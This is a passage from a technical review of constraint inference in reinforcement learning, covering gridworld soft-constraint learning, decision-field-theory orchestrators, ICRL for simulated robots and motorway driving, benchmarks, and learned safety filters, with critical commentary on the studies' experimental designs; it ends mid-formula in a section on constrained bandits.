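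The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here $\sigma_N$ is the standard deviation of the rewards without the learned penalties, and $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation with them. The same formula works for a single feature, such as the colour blue, if the designer uses only that feature's part of the penalty.

The researchers want penalties near zero to have small probabilities, but their formula gives a penalty of exactly zero a probability of 27%. It gives 50% to a penalty of $\sigma_p$ and 73% to one of $2\sigma_p$. The formula measures how large a penalty is compared with the spread of the rewards, whereas the Bayesian probabilities in the hospital and route examples measured how strong the evidence was. If $\sigma_p$ is 20, a serious rule with a penalty of 50 gets 82%, while a minor rule with a penalty of 5 gets 32%, only slightly more than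 the 27% for no rule at all. The minor rule gets 32% even if thousands of demonstrations confirm it.

### Tests on the grids

In the grids, a straight move subtracts 4 points, a diagonal move subtracts $4\sqrt2$ (about 5.7), reaching the goal adds 10, and each violation subtracts 50. The researchers first repeated Scobee and Sastry's test on the same grid, with hard constraints and moves that never fail. They drew 10 independent sets of 100 demonstrations and treated a feature as forbidden if its probability reached a chosen threshold.

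The best threshold was 0.6, which corresponds to a penalty of about $1.4\sigma_p$. At this threshold, MESC-IRL had a lower false-positive rate than the older method with few demonstrations and about the same rate with more. Thresholds above 0.7 reduced false positives further, but the model matched the demonstrations less well because it left out too many real constraints.

For soft constraints, the researchers generated random grids with six blue squares, six green ones and six other squares with penalties. Each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. This happens at least once in about 65% of ten-move trips, so even a careful demonstrator sometimes lands on a penalised square. MESC-IRL includes these random moves in its model, so it accounts for some accidental violations.

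Again using 10 sets of 100 demonstrations, Glazier and colleagues report that false positives fell sharply as the number of demonstrations grew, and that the method almost never added a constraint that did not exist. They counted a false positive only if the estimated probability exceeded the true one by more than a margin $\chi$, and they emphasise the results for a margin of 0.2 because it gave the lowest false-positive rate. But a larger margin can only reduce the count, so this choice favours a good result. By their formula, a transition with no penalty has a true probability of 27%, so at a margin of 0.2 a false penalty counts as an error only when it exceeds about $0.88\sigma_p$.

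The tests also leave out the main reason for learning soft constraints, which is that some rules matter more than others. Every violation carried a penalty of 50 points, the same as 12.5 straight moves, while crossing the grid takes only eight. The demonstrators would therefore seldom have had a reason to break a rule on purpose. A test with penalties of 5, 20 and 50 would have shown whether the method can distinguish a minor rule from a serious one.

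### Whether missed rules count

In 2021, Glazier and colleagues also counted false negatives, which are real constraints that the method misses or underestimates, and reported that these fell sharply with more demonstrations. A year later, they left out the false-negative rate, calling it "not a meaningful metric". They did so partly because Scobee and Sastry had reported only false positives, and partly because demonstrations may provide no information about squares far from any sensible route, so no method could learn whether those squares are forbidden.

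If neither the demonstrators nor the model's predicted routes go near a square, both counts are zero, so the gradient is zero and the square's penalty stays at zero. Suppose a grid has 18 penalised squares and eight lie far from every reasonable route. A method that found the other ten would have a false-negative rate of 44%, even though it had used all the available evidence.

This is a good argument against judging a learning method by the total number of rules it misses. It is less convincing when a designer wants to reuse the rules, as Glazier and colleagues do, because a missed rule may matter in the next task. A more useful measure would count, for the old task and then for the new one, only the missed rules that an agent pursuing the task reward alone would be likely to break.

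*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) describes later methods that use a learned model of the environment to generate synthetic training examples away from the demonstrated routes, where evidence is missing.

### Moving penalties to a new environment

To test transfer, Glazier and colleagues learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid. They then generated a second grid with a different start, goal, arrangement of colours and set of penalised squares, and 50 new demonstrations. One agent began learning with the penalties from the first grid, and another began from scratch. Averaged over 50 random grids, the agent with the transferred penalties learned faster, earned more reward and behaved more like the demonstrators.

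This agent had learned from 100 demonstrations in total and the other from only 50, so some of its advantage may come from having more data. A third agent trained on 100 demonstrations from the new grid would have separated the two effects. Both agents also had examples of correct behaviour in the new grid, which a designer who wants to reuse a rule may not have.

The experiment changed the layout but not the value of the task, so it did not test the case in which penalties are most likely to fail. As in the example of the two routes, an agent breaks the rule once doing so earns more reward than the penalty takes away.

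Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that differences in rewards or in the effects of actions can cancel out a reward correction transferred from one environment to another. If the designer instead transfers a separate cost and keeps a limit on it, the constraint still protects the critical parts the two environments share. They also find that learning a separate cost takes more data. Their upper bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor that includes $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9.

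If the agent will stay in the same environment, the simpler approach of learning a reward minus a cost loses little. Hugessen and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to full constraint inference if any positive multiple of a permitted cost function is also permitted. The usual method learns a cost and then a separate weight for it, but rescaling the cost has the same effect as changing the weight. In their tests on continuous control tasks, the simpler method performed as well as or better than the more complicated ones.

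Transfer can also work in physical tasks. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) describes a robot that learned to carry a tray safely and then did so near a T-shaped object absent from its training.

### Three ways to combine the policies

The policy that maximises the task reward minus the learned penalties already balances the two, so a designer who accepts those penalties needs nothing more. Glazier and colleagues add an orchestrator because they want to vary the balance and to imitate people, who do not always choose what is best by their own standards. Like the Pac-Man orchestrator, it combines two policies at every step, but it follows a fixed procedure instead of learning which policy to use.

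The nominal policy is based only on the task reward, while the constrained policy is based on both the reward and the penalties. Each has an estimate of the total future reward of every action. The researchers turn these estimates into probabilities, with higher probabilities for better actions, and compare three ways of combining the two sets of probabilities.

The greedy orchestrator takes the action with the highest estimate from either policy. As the 2021 paper defines it, this rule ignores the constraints, because penalties can only lower an estimate of future reward, so the nominal policy's estimate for an action is always at least as high as the constrained policy's. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues avoided this problem in *Making Human-Like Moral Decisions* (2022) by comparing the probabilities instead.

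The second orchestrator takes a weighted average of the two policies' probabilities for each action, then samples an action from the result. If the constrained policy has a weight of 0.7, an action with probability 0.8 under that policy and 0.2 under the nominal policy is chosen 62% of the time.

The third uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model in which a person's attention shifts between considerations. A student choosing lunch, for example, may think about taste, then health, then taste again. At each moment the student compares the dishes on one consideration only, and a preference gradually builds up. In the orchestrator, the considerations are the nominal and the constrained policy, and the weights $w_n$ and $w_c$ are the probabilities of attending to each. The preferences $P$ for the actions develop according to

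$$V(t)=C\,M\,W(t),\qquad P(t+1)=S\,P(t)+V(t+1).$$

The matrix $M$ contains the two policies' probabilities for each action, and $W(t)$ selects the policy the agent attends to. The contrast matrix $C$ compares each action with the average of the others, so $V(t)$ lists each action's momentary advantage. The matrix $S$ makes earlier preferences fade and makes a strong preference for one action lower the preference for similar actions. The agent takes either the action with the highest preference after a fixed number of steps or the first action whose preference reaches a set level.

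### The compromise action

People often choose a middle option over two extremes, which psychologists call the compromise effect. Glazier and colleagues use an example with three actions to argue that decision field theory can reproduce this effect but a weighted average cannot. In the table, $w$ is the weight on the nominal policy.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the nominal policy | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
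| Probability under the constrained policy | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | $1/2-w/3$ | 1/3 | $1/6+w/3$ |
| Advantage when attending to the nominal policy | −1/4 | 0 | +1/4 |
| Advantage when attending to the constrained policy | +1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |

Action 2 is the compromise, and its average is 1/3 at every weight. The other two averages always add up to 2/3, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more. Action 2 therefore never has the highest average on its own. At best, it ties with the other two, at a weight of 0.5.

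A weighted average can favour a compromise, but only one that is better than a mixture of the extremes. For example, if the probabilities of the three actions were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 under the nominal policy and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under the constrained one, equal weights would give averages of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the middle action would have the highest average.

Glazier and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that decision field theory favours action 2, rather than calculating it. The equations they print give the opposite result. Action 2 starts with a preference of zero and stays there, because it never has an advantage and the inhibition from the other two actions cancels out, their preferences being always equal and opposite. One of those two preferences is always above zero, so the agent never chooses action 2.

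Adding random noise to every step can change this. Action 2 resembles both extremes and inhibits them, so when noise raises the preference for action 2, the preferences for both extremes tend to fall. With enough noise and inhibition, action 2 can become the most frequent choice.

Their theorem is only that decision field theory can produce some pattern of choices that a weighted average cannot. This is still true for the probabilities in the example, but not for the reason they give. After one step with an attention weight of 0.55 on the nominal policy, the model as printed chooses action 3 in 55% of cases and action 1 in 45%, and never chooses action 2. A weighted average chooses action 2 in a third of cases, whatever the weight.

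Another theorem is that decision field theory can reproduce any pattern of choices if it has as many considerations as actions. The proof gives every action its own consideration, so the considerations no longer represent reward and constraints. A weighted average could also reproduce any pattern if the designer could similarly replace the two policies' probabilities. The researchers found that decision field theory with only the two original considerations could closely imitate 100 random weighted averages.

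### The test in 100 random worlds

Glazier and colleagues then combined the learned penalties with the orchestrators in 100 random grids. For each grid they calculated the best policy under the true penalties, used it to generate 200 demonstrations, and learned the penalties from these. They varied the weights in steps of 0.1 and generated 200 trips for each setting.

At every setting, the agent using decision field theory took shorter routes, broke fewer constraints and collected lower penalties than the one using a weighted average. Its routes were also closer to those of the best policy, especially when the constraints had a high weight. The researchers suggest that this is because the agent sometimes attends to the constraints alone, whereas averaging weakens their influence.

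A simpler explanation is that the weighted-average agent chooses more randomly. Suppose both policies give the best action a probability of 0.6 and two others 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted-average agent takes the best action only 60% of the time, so it chooses that action eight times in a row on fewer than 2% of trips. The agent using decision field theory takes it every time, because that action has the greatest advantage whichever policy the agent is attending to. The researchers could have tested this explanation with an agent that always takes the action with the highest weighted average.

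### Whether the agent behaves like people

No people took part in the 2021 paper's experiments, although its title refers to human-like trade-offs. The demonstrations came from a computed optimal policy, and the researchers left experiments with people for future work. Behaving more like an optimal policy is not evidence of behaving like a person, especially since the researchers chose the psychological model because people are not fully rational.

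Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend developed the model in 2001 to explain the compromise effect and two other patterns in human choices with one set of principles. Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp later compared it with two standard statistical models of choice in *Rigorously Testing Multialternative Decision Field Theory Against Random Utility Models*. But a model of how people choose between options may not describe how they follow rules on a route.

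Several of the same researchers next built a system that combines a fast solver, which relies on past trips, with a slow one, which uses decision field theory. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) tested it on ten random grids with 1,000 trips each. The system earned more reward and took less time than either solver alone, and after about 450 trips it used the fast solver more often than the slow one.

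They also report that the combined system's routes were more human-like than the fast solver's. But the "human-like" routes they used for comparison came from decision field theory, which was also the system's slow solver. The combined system was therefore bound to resemble them more closely than a solver that never used the theory.

Finally, Loreggia and colleagues collected choices from 185 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The survey presented each of the 81 squares of a grid as a road junction with up to eight roads. Each road had one score for how quickly it would lead to the destination and another for how safe it was. These scores were the two policies' probabilities, multiplied by 100. Each participant answered questions about nine junctions, giving about 21 answers per junction.

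The researchers generated 200 "human" trips from the share of people who chose each road and compared them with trips by the two orchestrators. They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The trips produced by decision field theory were closer to the human trips at every weight. The best match, a divergence of 0.262, came with a weight of 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on safety. The researchers conclude from this that the participants cared considerably more about safety.

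This is evidence that decision field theory describes such choices better than a randomly sampled weighted average does, but not that it describes them well. A divergence of 0.262 is far from zero, and the researchers do not report how much two samples of human trips would differ, which would show how close a match is possible. They also did not test an agent that always takes the action with the highest average, so the theory's advantage may again come from choosing less randomly.

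No participant travelled a whole route. Each "human" trip combines isolated answers from different people, so it cannot show how a person behaves after breaking one rule or taking a long detour. The participants saw the scores that the orchestrators use, so they did not have to work out which roads were safe. The survey tested how people combine two numbers. The researchers did not use MESC-IRL to learn any constraints from the participants' answers.

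The researchers could use the survey format to test the compromise effect directly, by offering people three roads with speed and safety scores of 17 and 50, 33 and 33, and 50 and 17, and counting how many choose the middle one. To test the learning method, they would need to record people who know the rules travelling whole routes, infer the penalties from those trips, and check whether the penalties predict what the same people do on a new map.

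## Constraint inference in driving and robot control

A program can compare every possible ban on a 9-by-9 grid, but not for a car, whose speed and position can take any value. The state of the four-legged Ant, a standard simulated robot, consists of 113 numbers. Rounding each number to one of ten levels would still leave $10^{113}$ states. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm also needs the probability of every next state, which nobody knows for a real car. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) removed the need to compare every ban and to know these probabilities by training a neural network to estimate which states and actions are allowed, including ones that no demonstration contains.

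### Two alternating steps

The network takes a state and an action and returns a score $f(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, with values near 1 for allowed actions. The score of a trajectory is the product of the scores of its actions, so one forbidden action makes the product almost zero.

Training alternates between a policy step and a constraint step. In the policy step, the program holds the scores fixed and looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

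$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]+\frac1\beta\,\mathcal H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[1-\prod_t f(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\le\varepsilon .$$

The entropy $\mathcal H(\pi)$ rewards varied choices, as the maximum entropy model requires. To enforce the ceiling $\varepsilon$, the program subtracts a weight $p$ times the expected violation from the reward, and raises $p$ while the policy exceeds the ceiling. The ceiling has to be slightly above zero because the network never returns a score of exactly 1.

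In the constraint step, the program holds the policy fixed and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log f\bigl(s^{(i)}_t,a^{(i)}_t\bigr)-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log f(s_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

The sum over the $N$ demonstrations raises the scores of moves the experts make, and the expectation lowers the scores of moves the policy makes. Where the experts and the policy behave alike, these effects cancel. Another term pulls all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

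Because the method multiplies the scores of individual moves, a long trip can get a low total score even when every move scores close to 1. A trip of 100 moves that each score 0.99 has a total score of only 0.37, and with 1,000 such moves the total is 0.00004. The network therefore has to give every permitted move a score very close to 1, or it will reject long trips that break no rule.

The method needs a simulator in which the agent can try out each new policy, but it doesn't need transition probabilities. The early policies often break the rule. Anwar and colleagues suggest future work on learning from recorded data alone, because systems such as industrial plants are hard to simulate.

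### One round with a speed limit

Suppose careful drivers on an empty motorway obey a 120 km/h limit that the designer of a self-driving car doesn't know about. The car chooses one speed per trip, and its task reward rises by 1 for every extra 20 km/h. Every speed starts with the same score of 0.5. The table shows one round, with $\beta=1$ and a step size of 4. In the policy step, the car chooses each speed with a probability proportional to $e^{r}f$.

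| Speed (km/h) | Task reward | Experts' trips | Car's trips before | Score after the constraint step | Car's trips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 30% | 3% | 0.63 | 6% |
| 120 | 2 | 70% | 9% | 0.77 | 21% |
| 140 | 3 | 0% | 24% | 0.38 | 29% |
| 160 | 4 | 0% | 64% | 0.22 | 44% |

The car now breaks the limit on 72% of trips instead of 88%. It drives at 140 km/h more often than before, because the constraint step lowered the score of 160 km/h more than that of 140 km/h. A second round reduces the share of trips above the limit to 50%, and further rounds push it towards zero.

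In this example, neither the experts nor the car drove at 130 km/h. A neural network would still return a score for that speed by interpolating between speeds that were driven, so the learned limit could lie almost anywhere between 120 and 140. A wrong task reward can also lead to a false limit, as with other inferences from detours.

### Tests on simulated robots

Anwar and colleagues trained their agents in environments without constraints and tested them in copies of those environments where the first violation ended the run. In one environment, an agent on a rectangular track earns 3 points whenever it moves onto a golden tile. An agent trained only on points steps back and forth on the same tile, while the expert drives around the track as the designer intended. The agent trained with their method learned from the expert to drive around, so in this case the demonstrations corrected a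 badly designed reward rather than adding a rule of conduct.

The other tests used the Ant and a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah. Both robots can move backwards more easily than forwards, so the researchers forbade positions more than 3 units behind the starting point. On both robots, the method and a comparison method matched the experts' rewards. The comparison method trains a classifier to distinguish the experts' moves from the agent's and adds the logarithm of its output to the task reward. A simpler classifier did much worse.

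The researchers also reused the constraints learned on the Ant for two other robots, a moving point and an Ant with two disabled legs. These robots reached expert level only with the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method. With the constraints from the two comparison methods, they broke no rules but earned less than robots that ignored the constraint altogether, probably because the learned constraints forbade too much. All three methods would have ranked equally on violations alone.

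Constraints can only transfer between robots if they depend on something the robots have in common. To transfer the constraint to the moving point, the researchers therefore relearned it from the Ant's horizontal position alone, which meant choosing in advance which two of the 113 numbers the network could use.

### A benchmark with known answers

Real drivers' constraints are unknown, so recordings of their driving cannot be used to check whether an inferred constraint is correct. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore chose the constraints themselves and used agents trained under those constraints as the experts.

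Five of their tasks use simulated robots that must not go beyond a certain position. Two use HighD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, which they split into 3,041 scenes. The agent controls one car among the recorded ones. In one task it must stay below 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and in the other it must keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles.

They compared four methods. Anwar and colleagues designed the maximum entropy method, and the reward-penalty and classifier methods are versions of the two they used for comparison. The variational method, which Liu, Luo and colleagues introduced, learns a probability distribution for each score instead of a single number. The agent has to respect constraints drawn from these distributions, so it is more cautious where there is little evidence.

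Each cell gives the share of 100 test runs with at least one violation, followed by the average reward collected before any violation.

| Task | Reward penalty | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0%; 3,480 | 47%; 870 | 40%; 3,020 | 0%; 3,810 |
| Ant | 0%; 7,210 | 0%; 12,000 | 0%; 8,550 | 2%; 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 100%; 0.85 | 58%; 5.73 | 73%; 1.02 | 39%; 6.64 |
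| Walker | 0%; 28.4 | 0%; 48.7 | 19%; 127 | 7%; 93.4 |
| Swimmer | 42%; 578 | 84%; 141 | 88%; 63.7 | 59%; 191 |
| Motorway, speed | 14%; −19.3 | 33%; −0.29 | 31%; 0.97 | 24%; −0.90 |
| Motorway, distance | 19%; −17.0 | 33%; 3.84 | 41%; 2.15 | 31%; 4.60 |

On average across the seven tasks, the variational method broke the rule in 23% of runs and the maximum entropy method in 42%. No method was best on every task. On the motorway, the reward-penalty method had the fewest violations but by far the lowest rewards, so it drove badly. The variational method still broke the speed limit in about a quarter of runs and the distance limit in almost a third.

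The maximum entropy method matched the experts on HalfCheetah in Anwar and colleagues' own tests, but broke the same position limit in 40% of the benchmark's runs. Part of the difference may come from how the two teams count violations. Anwar and colleagues report the share of time steps with a violation, while the benchmark reports the share of runs with at least one, so a single violation in a 1,000-step run is a rate of 0.1% in their tests but counts as a full violation in the benchmark.

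Liu, Luo and colleagues also mixed violations into the demonstrations. A network that compares frequencies can tolerate some violations, unlike Scobee and Sastry's algorithm. In the speed example, if 5% of experts drove too fast, the scores would settle at a point where the car also drove too fast on about 5% of trips. In the HalfCheetah tests, violations increased as the share of contaminated demonstrations rose from 20% to 50% and then 80%. The maximum entropy method performed best, though it too did much worse at 80%.

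When the motorway agent had to learn the speed and distance limits together, its violation rates stayed about the same but its rewards fell considerably.

The motorway tests use recordings of real traffic, but they show less about human driving than they might appear to, because the recorded drivers were the surrounding traffic and not the demonstrators. At 40 metres per second, a car covers the required 20-metre gap in half a second, which few careful drivers would consider safe. Gaurav and colleagues also tested their method for soft constraints on HighD and on ExiD, a dataset of motorway lane changes. Their constraint step compares the experts with all the policies found so far, not just the latest. This presumably keeps a speed's lowered score from rising again once the car no longer chooses that speed.

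### Whether a penalty is enough

These methods contain three nested searches, for a constraint $c$, a weight $p$ and a policy $\pi$:

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{p\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\bigl[J(\pi_E,\,r-pc)-J(\pi,\,r-pc)\bigr].$$

Here $J(\pi,g)$ is the expected total of $g$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the experts' policy. The search finds a cost that makes the experts look as good as possible compared with the best alternative. Hugessen and colleagues' simpler method learns the product of $p$ and $c$ as a single penalty. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a post about applying their method, motivates the simplification by arguing that knowing the task reward ought to make the problem easier than inferring a whole reward function, but the extra search may make it harder.

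The tests covered the benchmark's five robot tasks, with five runs per task. The basic version broke constraints less often than the maximum entropy method, and the difference was statistically significant on three of four summary statistics. An improved version also earned significantly more reward on all four statistics. Most of the improvement came from discouraging any penalty on moves that the experts made. Separate value estimates for reward and penalty, together with periodic resets of part of the network, added a little more.

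The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the weight, because the two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms. Hugessen and colleagues tried to remove this difference by reimplementing the maximum entropy method with their own algorithm, but the reimplementation performed poorly. They conclude that the simpler approach can compete, but explicitly don't claim that it is always better. Results also varied widely between runs of the same method.

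When some of the HalfCheetah demonstrations contained violations, the improved version obtained more reward on average than the maximum entropy method, but the difference was significant only when 20% of the demonstrations contained them. Both methods produced almost no violations. The older reward-penalty method obtained no reward before its first violation.

### Moving to new rewards or dynamics

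Yue and colleagues used four 7-by-7 grids to test their claim that a transferred penalty may fail to enforce a rule. In the original grids, reaching the goal earned 1 point and 5% of moves were random. In the new grids, the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15 points and 10% of moves were random. Agents with the transferred penalties entered forbidden squares in the new grids, while agents with a separately learned cost capped at zero learned to avoid them and earned as much as the experts.

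Another test with a soft constraint changed only the reward. The penalty still worked when the goal was worth 1.4 points but failed at 1.6, while the separate cost kept behaviour safe up to 2 points, the highest value tested.

They also used HalfCheetah, where the penalty method learned to avoid violations faster in the original environment but broke the rule in the new one, where the separate cost did better. In the new environment, the researchers multiplied the reward by only 1.1, which has the same effect as cutting the penalty by 9%, but they also added noise to the robot's observations, so the test doesn't show which change caused the failures. The test included only three runs and used the basic version of Hugessen and colleagues' method, not the improved one.

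A separate cost isn't always safe either. Yue and colleagues give an example with a soft constraint that caps the expected cost at 0.8. A route passes through a place with a true cost of 1. (These numbers omit their discount, which multiplies all the costs equally.) A learner that estimates the cost at 0.85, which fits the demonstrations as well as the true value does, correctly rules out the route. In a new environment, the move into that place succeeds only 90% of the time. The true expected cost is then 0.9, still above the ceiling, but the estimated cost falls to 0.765, so the agent takes a forbidden route.

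Hugessen and colleagues say their approach loses nothing in transfer, which seems to contradict these results. However, Yue and colleagues transferred the learned penalty with its old weight. Hugessen and colleagues would instead treat the penalty as a cost with an upper limit and let training find a new weight in the new environment.

In the speed example, suppose the car has learned a penalty of 3 for driving at 160 km/h. It earns 4 − 3 = 1 point at that speed and 2 points at the permitted 120 km/h, so it keeps to the limit. For an urgent delivery, the designer doubles the task reward. The car now earns 8 − 3 = 5 points at 160 km/h and 4 at 120 km/h, so it breaks the limit. If the designer instead treats the penalty as a cost that may not exceed zero, training raises the weight on that cost until the car slows down, which happens once the weight exceeds 4/3.

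The two positions are therefore compatible. A designer can learn the penalty by the simpler method and still enforce it as a constraint elsewhere, though this requires a constrained training run in each new environment. Neither team tested this combination, and it could fail if the learned penalty is slightly above zero for permitted moves. A penalty of 0.01 per move adds up to 10 over 1,000 moves, so long trips would exceed a ceiling of zero even if every move were permitted. The designer would have to set small penalties to zero before enforcing the constraint.

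### Imitation without a learned constraint

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train an agent, SCOPIL, to maximise the task reward while staying close to the demonstrations, without learning a constraint or a penalty. SCOPIL measures its distance from the demonstrations by the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the recorded moves, which is small if the agent would probably have made the same moves. It adjusts the weight on this term during training the way other methods adjust the weight on a cost.

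SCOPIL was tested on a marble maze, in which the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole. In the simplest version, the ball must not cross a line or enter a circle. All agents except the one that followed only reward learned from 40 demonstrated games.

| Agent | Violations per game | Average reward | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPIL | 0.087 | −13.46 | 1 million |
| Anwar and colleagues' method | 1.54 | −11.88 | 8 million |
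| Reward only | 1.99 | −11.31 | 1 million |

Papadopoulos and Vouros think Anwar and colleagues' method failed because the demonstrations passed the circle on both sides. The agent seems to have learned a path between the two routes, straight through the circle. A similar difficulty arises in driving when some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right. When the demonstrations covered both sides equally from every starting point, SCOPIL made only 0.025 violations per game and earned slightly more reward than the demonstrators.

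On the version with seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL averaged 1.71 violations per game. The demonstrators had entered a forbidden area only twice in 40 games, both times at the start. The researchers tested no other method on this version because SCOPIL had already performed best on the simplest one, so it is unclear whether 1.71 is a good result.

The test games also began from the same positions as the demonstrations, so they show that SCOPIL can repeat careful behaviour, but not that it can apply the rule in a different maze. SCOPIL produces no constraint that a designer could inspect or transfer. If the hole moved, imitating the demonstrations would steer the ball towards the hole's old position.

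### Different aims and unknown rewards

The methods above all rely on a known task reward. Shah and colleagues' method for travellers with different preferences avoids this assumption by estimating the preferences together with the bans. A table in Liu and colleagues' survey lists 18 methods, of which 14 handle continuous states but only four learn from more than one agent.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) presents CoCoRL, a method that doesn't need to know the demonstrators' rewards. It relies on convexity, meaning that a mixture of permitted behaviours is also permitted, which holds whenever the rules limit averages. Suppose one safe driver spends 10 minutes per hour in the fast lane and changes lanes twice, and another spends 4 minutes there and changes lanes 8 times. An agent that drove like each of them half the time would average 7 minutes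 and 5 lane changes per hour. Whatever the drivers' reasons for driving as they did, the agent would satisfy any limit on a weighted sum of these two numbers that both drivers satisfy.

The paper proves that CoCoRL produces safe policies and that, if the demonstrators are close to optimal, these policies approach the best possible ones as demonstrations accumulate. It also proves that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee safety, which supports Yue and colleagues' position. In tests on small discrete environments and a simulated driving task with several constraints, methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often performed poorly. However, CoCoRL ensures safety by allowing only mixtures of what the demonstrators did, so an agent with few demonstrations would have to avoid some harmless driving.

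Another way to reduce the need for expert demonstrations is to ask people which of two recorded trips is safer. Researchers usually interpret the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring trip A to trip B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_B-c_A)}},$$

where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the costs of the two trips. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) argues that this model underestimates risk, because safety costs are lopsided, with many small values and a few enormous ones. The formula suggests why. If trip B costs 5 more than trip A, people prefer A 99.3% of the time, and if B costs 50 more they practically always do. The answers hardly differ, so they can't show whether B was a near miss or a fatal crash. The paper's alternative, PbCRL, matched the true safety requirements more closely than existing methods and did better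 on both safety and reward. It also trains in two stages, which reduces the number of comparisons people have to make while the agent is learning.

### Constraints as safety filters

A learned constraint can also protect a controller that already exists. A safety filter leaves the controller's actions alone unless they would lead to danger, and then changes them as little as possible. Engineers often build such filters from a control barrier function $B(x)$, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If the controller proposes an action $u_{\text{ref}}$, the filter solves

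$$\min_u\;\|u-u_{\text{ref}}\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot B(x,u)+\alpha B(x)\ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes. Suppose $B$ is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 5 metres per second from 5 metres away and at up to 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, and it has to stop at the wall.

A barrier based on distance alone works only for a robot that can stop instantly. For a car, the barrier has to exclude every state from which a crash is unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues showed that constraint inference recovers this set under ideal conditions. The set depends on the vehicle's brakes, which makes it harder to transfer to other vehicles but is useful in a filter for the same car.

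Yang and Sibai (2025) implement this idea in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. Their program runs the unprotected controller from many starting points and uses a learned constraint to label each state as safe or unsafe. It then trains a neural network on these labels to act as the barrier function. The method requires a controller that can do the task but ignores safety. Unlike Anwar and colleagues' method, it also requires the equations of motion. The next table compares the resulting filter with one trained on the true labels.

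| Task | Learned labels: collisions | Learned labels: goal reached | True labels: collisions | True labels: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot and round obstacle | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car and square obstacle | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor drone near the ground | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

Yang and Sibai call the two filters' performance comparable, which is fair for the pendulum and the car but not for the drone. The drone's problem came partly from a shortcut. To save time, the program searched a coarse grid of possible actions for one that the current constraint allowed, instead of retraining the barrier in every round. Without the shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3% and the drone reached its goal in 87.6% of runs, but training took about a quarter longer. Using the learned constraint directly,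 to check each action on the same grid one step ahead, led to collisions in 32% of runs. As with the Pac-Man supervisor, checking one move at a time can reveal a danger too late to avoid it.

Two older methods that learn barriers from demonstrations did far worse on the drone, colliding in 66% and 75% of runs. Neither uses the unprotected controller, so they need another source of unsafe examples. One treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and the other treats states as unsafe if they follow from actions the expert would probably not take. Yang and Sibai's program can instead use states where the controller would have gone and the expert did not. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* also addresses the lack of unsafe examples.

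The learned constraint was still too strict in places. In the task with the round obstacle, it marked distant, harmless areas as unsafe because no demonstration passed through them.

The filter's performance also depends heavily on the score above which the program labels a state unsafe. Yang and Sibai used values from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on the task, and recommend trying several and keeping the one that works best on validation data. They could count collisions because they knew where the obstacles were. A designer who is learning a rule that nobody can state, such as how closely a car may follow another, would need people to judge which trial runs were unsafe.

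## Bandits that observe the cost of each action

A designer can sometimes measure an action's cost instead of asking people to judge whether the action was unsafe. For example, a clinic that tries a new drug can measure each patient's side effects, so a learning agent can observe a cost as well as a reward after every choice. The agent doesn't know in advance which treatments have too many side effects, but unlike the film recommender, it can keep correcting its estimates while in use.

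Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study this problem for linear rewards and costs. At each round the agent receives a set of possible actions, each described by a list of numbers $x$. It picks one and observes

$$R_t=\theta^\top x_t+\text{noise},\qquad C_t=\mu^\top x_t+\text{noise},$$

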